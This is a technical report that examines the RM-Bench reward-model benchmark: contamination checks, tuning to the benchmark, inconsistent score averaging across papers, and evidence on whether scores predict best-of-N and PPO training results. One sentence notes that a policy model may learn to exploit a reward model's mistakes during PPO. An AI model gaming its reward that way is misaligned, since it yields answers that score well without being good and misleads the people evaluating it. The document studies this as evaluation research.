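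Contamination, meaning benchmark items in the training data, could also raise scores, and it can happen by accident. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) had already been submitted when a RewardBench maintainer told its team that 42 of their prompts shared a run of at least seven words with RewardBench prompts, although the answers were different.

To check for contamination, Skywork's team removed every training item that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt. This would miss prompts shorter than 13 words, but a later check looked for shared runs of 5 to 13 words in both prompts and answers. A large language model reviewed the new matches, and the team concluded that none was real contamination. Neither check would reliably catch reworded items, but both were fairly thorough, and there is no evidence that the team trained on RM-Bench.

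The Llama and Qwen models have the same number of parameters and were trained on the same 26 million pairs, but their RM-Bench scores differ by 10.2 points, so the training data alone does not account for the 92.8%. The gap between them is smaller on every other benchmark, at 2.7 to 8.3 points. The cause of the RM-Bench gap remains unexplained, but leakage into the base models' original training is unlikely, because Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, three months before RM-Bench appeared.

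Outside the Skywork series, some models with high RM-Bench scores do less well on other tests. *RLBFF* reports that the generative model RewardAnything-8B beats Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward on RM-Bench, 83.1% to 70.7%, but loses to it on JudgeBench, 62.6% to 66.9%. On JudgeBench, a judge that compares two answers must pick the right one in both orders to get credit. RewardAnything was right 77.1% of the time when the correct answer came first and 65.1% when it came second, so it partly judged by position.

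### Tuning a model to the benchmark

Some developers openly adapted their models to RM-Bench. Nvidia's Flexible Principles models judge whether an answer satisfies a stated principle, and the researchers chose a principle to suit each category of the benchmark. When they used "accuracy of information" for every category instead, the scalar version's score fell from 83.6% to 81.9%. Choosing principles by category therefore gave it a slight advantage over models that get no hint about the category.

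Wang, Donoway and Murfet used RM-Bench as a training target to reduce style bias. They estimated how giving each training pair more weight would change a reward model's loss on the Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons. They then retrained the model with weights chosen to make it worse on Easy and better on Hard. Hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, Easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, and the overall score hardly changed. A target with separate goals for each domain raised the overall score by 1.7 points but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3. A higher RM-Bench score can therefore come with worse performance elsewhere, especially when the benchmark has guided the training.

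### Why papers disagree about the same model

Published scores for a single reward model can differ by several points, and for a prompted language model by much more.

| Model | In *RM-R1* | In *Skywork-Reward-V2* |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 | 71.8 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 68.3 | 72.1 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 70.9 | 75.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.0 | 74.5 |

One reason is that papers average the scores differently. RM-Bench's official score gives the four domains equal weight. Averaging over prompts instead gives Math and Safety 73% of the weight, which usually raises the result. A footnote in *RLBFF* says the paper introducing RewardAnything mistakenly averaged over prompts. Recalculating from the domain scores raises RewardAnything's result from 83.1% to about 86.3%, slightly above the 86.2% that Nvidia reported as the top score.

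Nvidia's papers are inconsistent in the same way. *HelpSteer3-Preference* and *RLBFF* give one reward model identical domain scores and the same overall score, 79.9%, but its Hard accuracy is 71.1% in the first and 63.5% in the second. In the first paper, the Easy, Normal and Hard scores average 83.0%, which matches the average of the domain scores weighted by the number of prompts. In the second, they average 79.9%, the same as the overall score. The 7.6-point difference in Hard accuracy therefore seems to come entirely from how the scores were averaged, so the multilingual model's 80.0% in the earlier table is too high to compare directly with the 46.6% from October 2024.

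Skywork's scores probably use the prompt average too. For Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, Liu, Zeng and colleagues list a Hard accuracy of 47.8%, which is much closer to the 48.0% in *HelpSteer3-Preference* than to the 43.1% in *RLBFF*. Averaging over prompts would raise the overall scores of the nine reward models in *RLBFF* by 1.6 to 4.4 points. This could explain most of the disagreement over InternLM2 and INF-ORM, but the 13.5-point gap for Claude is too large and may also reflect differences in model version and prompt wording.

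The Skywork models that scored 92.8% and 96.0% would still lead all the others if their scores were 4.4 points lower. Skywork's table lists the October 2024 leader at 71.8% instead of 70.1%, so the gain from that model to the best Skywork-V2 model is about 24 points, not 26.

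## Do scores on RM-Bench and similar tests predict how useful a reward model is?

RM-Bench scores help identify bad reward models, and higher scores tend to go with better results in best-of-N sampling. But the scores are a poor guide to which of several decent reward models will train the best policy model. The most direct test included 14 reward models that their developers had not deliberately broken. Of these, the three with the highest RM-Bench scores gave the worst PPO results.

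RM-Bench uses a fixed, published set of prompts and answers, and a reward model only has to put two of the answers in the right order. During training, the reward model scores answers from the policy model, and each update moves the policy model toward answers that earn high scores. The policy model may come to write answers unlike any in the benchmark, including ones that exploit the reward model's mistakes. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the link between a reward model's accuracy and the trained model's performance as still "poorly understood".

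Much of the evidence for this criticism comes from other benchmarks. The evidence on RM-Bench itself consists of the correlation of 0.55 that Liu and colleagues found with four reward models, a small overlap with PPE's training experiment, and a larger test in the RewardBench 2 paper from June 2025. No later study appears to have repeated that larger test.

### PPE's nine reward models

Frick and colleagues chose nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to generate 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them all. For each reward model, they built training pairs from the answer it scored highest, as the better answer, and one from a randomly drawn rank, as the worse. They then used DPO to train a policy model on each reward model's pairs, so the nine policy models differed only in which reward model was used. Over six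 days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users compared the nine with one another and with unmodified Llama models, and cast 12,190 votes.

The nine policy models received Arena scores between 1172 and 1216, so the best would beat the worst in about 56% of votes. Four of the nine scored slightly below the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (1178), within the margin of error, so training with those four reward models had no detectable benefit.

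RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena scores, so they did not help to choose among the nine reward models. All nine did well on RewardBench, so the result is weak evidence of how well it separates good reward models from bad ones. Accuracy on PPE's own human votes was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.77. That figure is probably too high, because the votes in the benchmark and the votes on the trained models came from the same site, and Frick and colleagues compared many metrics on only nine data points.

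Five of the nine reward models also appear in RM-Bench's first results.

| Reward model | RM-Bench average | Arena score | Arena score, style-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 | 1176 | 1171 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 69.5 | 1172 | 1170 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 69.0 | 1200 | 1197 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 68.3 | 1173 | 1170 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 67.1 | 1204 | 1201 |

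The reward model with the lowest RM-Bench score produced the most popular policy model. The correlation between the first two columns, calculated for this report, is −0.61, but five models are far too few to draw a conclusion. The 95% interval runs from −0.97 to 0.59, and the RM-Bench scores span only three points. *Think Twice* (2025) lists an RM-Bench score of 67.3% for one more of the nine models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, and adding it weakens the correlation to −0.33. For the original five models, the correlation becomes positive, at 0.52, when only the Math domain is used.

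Voters' taste for long, formatted answers does not explain the negative correlation in this small group. It could have, because a reward model that resists style would score worse if voters favor style. Frick and colleagues checked this by recalculating the Arena scores to account for length and Markdown. The ranking stayed the same except that the last three models tied, and the gap between first and last shrank only from 44 points to 39. RM-Bench's correlation with the adjusted scores is −0.63. Hard accuracy, which should benefit most from the adjustment, correlates at −0.55 before it and −0.50 after it.

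The experiment used one base model and only DPO, which trains on answers collected beforehand. In PPO, the policy model generates answers during training and can learn to produce new kinds of answer that the reward model overrates. That can't happen in this DPO setup, so the results may not carry over to PPO.

### RewardBench 2's seventeen reward models

Malik and colleagues tested 17 of their own reward models with both best-of-N sampling and PPO. The policy model was Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that had not yet had preference training. For best-of-N, it generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. For PPO, the researchers averaged its scores on nine tests. Its average was 54.1 before PPO, and a comparable model trained with DPO reached 60.3.

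Across all 17 reward models, RM-Bench scores have a correlation of 0.85 with the PPO results. Most of that correlation comes from the three models trained on swapped preferences, as with the correlations between benchmarks. The table shows the correlation without those three. These figures were calculated for this report from the scores in the paper.

| Benchmark | Correlation with best-of-N (14 reward models) | Correlation with PPO (14 reward models) |
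|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 0.81 | −0.72 |
| RewardBench | 0.43 | −0.81 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.65 | −0.72 |
| PPE, checkable answers | 0.85 | −0.72 |
| PPE, human votes | 0.88 | −0.29 |

Scores on every benchmark correlate positively with best-of-N results and negatively with PPO results, so the problem is not specific to RM-Bench. Grouping the reward models by base model and training data shows why.

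| Reward models | Number | RM-Bench | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base, Tulu data with or without Skywork data | 9 | 65.9–69.1 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu base, Skywork data only | 2 | 66.1–67.3 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct base | 3 | 70.1–71.2 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Tulu base, swapped preferences | 3 | 33.1–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The nine reward models in the first row are on-policy, which means they share the policy model's lineage, and their training prompts match those used in PPO. All nine did about equally well. The Llama-based reward models had the highest RM-Bench scores and the best results in best-of-N, yet PPO with them barely improved on the starting score of 54.1. The two trained only on Skywork's data fell in between. They share the policy model's lineage, but their training prompts don't match those used in PPO.

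The Llama-based reward models could evidently judge Tulu's answers, since they picked the best ones in best-of-N, but training the policy model on their scores gave poor results. Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with a smaller penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the gap remained. They also found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model's family, but did not show that this caused the poor results.

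The correlation of −0.72 therefore arises because the mismatched reward models in this sample happened to have high RM-Bench scores, and a different mix would give a different number. It does not mean that raising a reward model's RM-Bench score makes it less useful for training. Among the nine matched reward models, PPO results differ by only 1.2 points, which leaves almost no variation to predict, and the best result came from the one with the lowest RM-Bench score. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs, which may have hidden differences such as a policy model that improved at first and later got worse.

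These results are compatible with the positive correlation Liu and colleagues found. All their models came from the Tulu family, so lineage did not vary. Their reward models also scored no higher than 60.1% on RM-Bench. In the RewardBench 2 experiment, differences in that low range were also associated with differences in training results.

### Why equally accurate reward models can train differently

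Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, studied the question in an artificial setting where the right scores are known. They trained ten reward models from the same Llama model, swapping a different share of the preference labels for each. Each one in turn then played the true judge while the other nine served as imperfect substitutes. For each of the 90 combinations, they measured how much of the possible improvement the substitute delivered:

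$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is the average score from the true judge, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy model, $\pi$ is the one optimised with the substitute, and $\pi^*$ is the one optimised with the true judge. If optimising with the true judge raises $J$ by 4 points and optimising with the substitute raises it by 3, the ratio is 0.75.

The substitutes' accuracy on RewardBench items correlated with this ratio at 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO. The paper's abstract calls the relationship weak, but these correlations are stronger than that suggests. Still, substitutes of similar accuracy often gave quite different results. The experiment also favoured accuracy as a predictor, because the reward models differed only in the noise in their labels and had none of the mismatches of lineage and prompts that mattered for RewardBench 2.

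Wen and colleagues replaced the test answers with answers from the policy model being optimised, but this did not consistently improve the predictions. The rank correlation rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO but fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N. It may therefore matter little that GPT-4o wrote most of RM-Bench's answers.

Other findings are less favourable to RM-Bench. For PPO, the most predictive test pairs compared a very good answer with a middling one, probably because training pushes the policy model toward answers that already score well. RM-Bench never compares two right answers of different quality. Tests with more answers per prompt also predicted better, even at the same labelling cost. RM-Bench has six answers per prompt, but they are restyled versions of just two.

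Accuracy also became a worse predictor of PPO results when Wen and colleagues rewrote more of the test prompts. Wu and colleagues' reWordBench (2025) adds typos and paraphrases to RewardBench items, and reward models that did well on the originals make more mistakes on the altered versions. Malik and colleagues cite reWordBench as evidence of reward models' "surprising brittleness". RM-Bench never rewords its prompts, so a high Hard accuracy does not rule out this weakness.

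A further objection is that accuracy ignores the size of the gap between two scores. In RM-Bench's Schrödinger's cat example, a lead of 0.01 points counts as a complete success. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that such small gaps can make training very slow. Their key quantity is reward variance, which measures how widely a reward model's scores spread over the answers that the policy model is likely to write. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

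$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_0(\cdot|x)}[R(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score and $\pi_0$ is the starting policy model. Suppose there are three possible answers to a prompt: a right one, a plausible wrong one and gibberish. Reward model A scores them 1.0, 0.9 and −1, and reward model B scores them 1.0, 0.2 and −1. Both rank the answers perfectly. If the policy model writes the first two equally often and never writes gibberish, the variance is 0.0025 under A and 0.16 under B. B's variance is 64 times higher, so the minimum training time under A is four times as long, other things being equal.

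Razin and colleagues also proved that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy model arbitrarily more slowly than one that gets almost every comparison wrong, and that the best reward model for one policy model may be a poor choice for another. Both proofs assume a simplified policy model with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer, and they don't establish how often these outcomes occur. Their experiments with language models of up to eight billion parameters agreed with the theory. In some cases, a substitute reward model with higher variance trained a policy model better than the true reward did. The finding that the best reward model depends on the policy model is consistent with the RewardBench 2 results, although Malik and colleagues attribute those results to lineage and prompts, not to variance.

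Generative reward models can also choose the right answer for the wrong reason, which accuracy scores don't show. *R-Align* compared two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks: HelpSteer3, RewardBench 2 and PPE's human votes. It then used each to train the same policy model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on outside tests the policy model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, compared the reward models' written reasons with reference explanations. When RRM-32B picked the right answer on HelpSteer3, its reasons were wrong 59.0% of the time, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B.

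Across seven reward models, accuracy on the three benchmarks correlated with the training results at only 0.22 to 0.38, while the share of items a model got right for the right reason correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. Much of this contrast comes from RRM-32B. Recalculating from the paper's scores without that model gives correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure. Accuracy was thus a fair guide to six of the reward models but not to RRM-32B, the one a developer would most need to avoid.

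*R-Align* also examined the reasons two RM-R1 models gave for their choices. The reasoning-trained 32-billion-parameter version scores higher on RM-Bench than the chat-based version, but it gave wrong reasons for 50.7% of its correct choices on HelpSteer3, compared with 32.9% for the chat-based version. *R-Align* did not test either model in a training run, so this is only a hint that RM-Bench could give the higher score to the reward model that is worse for training.

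### The case for fixed tests

The main argument for static benchmarks is that they are faster and less expensive to run than training experiments. According to Malik and colleagues, RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes for a typical eight-billion-parameter reward model. RM-Bench has a similar number of answers to score, so it should take about as long. A training experiment requires training and evaluating a new policy model for every reward model, and Frick and colleagues limited theirs to nine reward models because of the expense. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) calls direct evaluation of RLHF outcomes "often infeasible" for this reason.

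A training run is also an imperfect way to judge a reward model. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the result depends on the algorithm, the policy model, the computing budget and the settings as well as the reward model. When a policy model turns out badly, the developer can't easily tell which of these caused it. A fixed test at least measures the reward model separately, and anyone can repeat it.

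Fixed tests catch very bad reward models. In the RewardBench 2 experiment, the reward model that scored 33.1% on RM-Bench lowered the policy model's score from 54.1 to 38.0, and the one that scored 50.7% left it almost unchanged at 54.2. All nine matched reward models that scored above 65% raised it to about 60. But catching very bad reward models is easy enough that every benchmark in the comparison does it, and it doesn't help a developer choose among public reward models that are all reasonably good.

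The evidence for best-of-N is stronger. RM-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.81 with best-of-N results across 14 reward models, and Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 for RewardBench 2 scores across 113. This makes sense because best-of-N resembles the test, in that the policy model doesn't change and the reward model only has to pick out a good answer. However, Malik and colleagues deliberately used a fairly weak policy model. When they tried stronger ones, so many of the 16 answers were right that the choice of reward model made less difference. A developer with a strong policy model and easy prompts may therefore gain little from a higher-scoring reward model.

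Some critics would keep fixed tests but interpret the scores differently. Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted its Arena results better than its average score did, perhaps because a policy model can exploit any weak spot. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) likewise favours leaderboards designed to reveal shortcomings. Using the weakest domain does not improve RM-Bench's predictions in the five-model comparison, where InternLM2-7B had the lowest worst-domain score (49.7%, in Code) but the highest Arena score.

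Malik and colleagues advise developers who plan to use PPO to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model. Their results support this. Among reward models trained on the combined Tulu and Skywork data, those built on Llama scored higher on RM-Bench than those built on Tulu models. But PPO training with the Llama versions produced scores of 54.5 and 55.8, compared with 59.8 to 60.4 with the Tulu versions.
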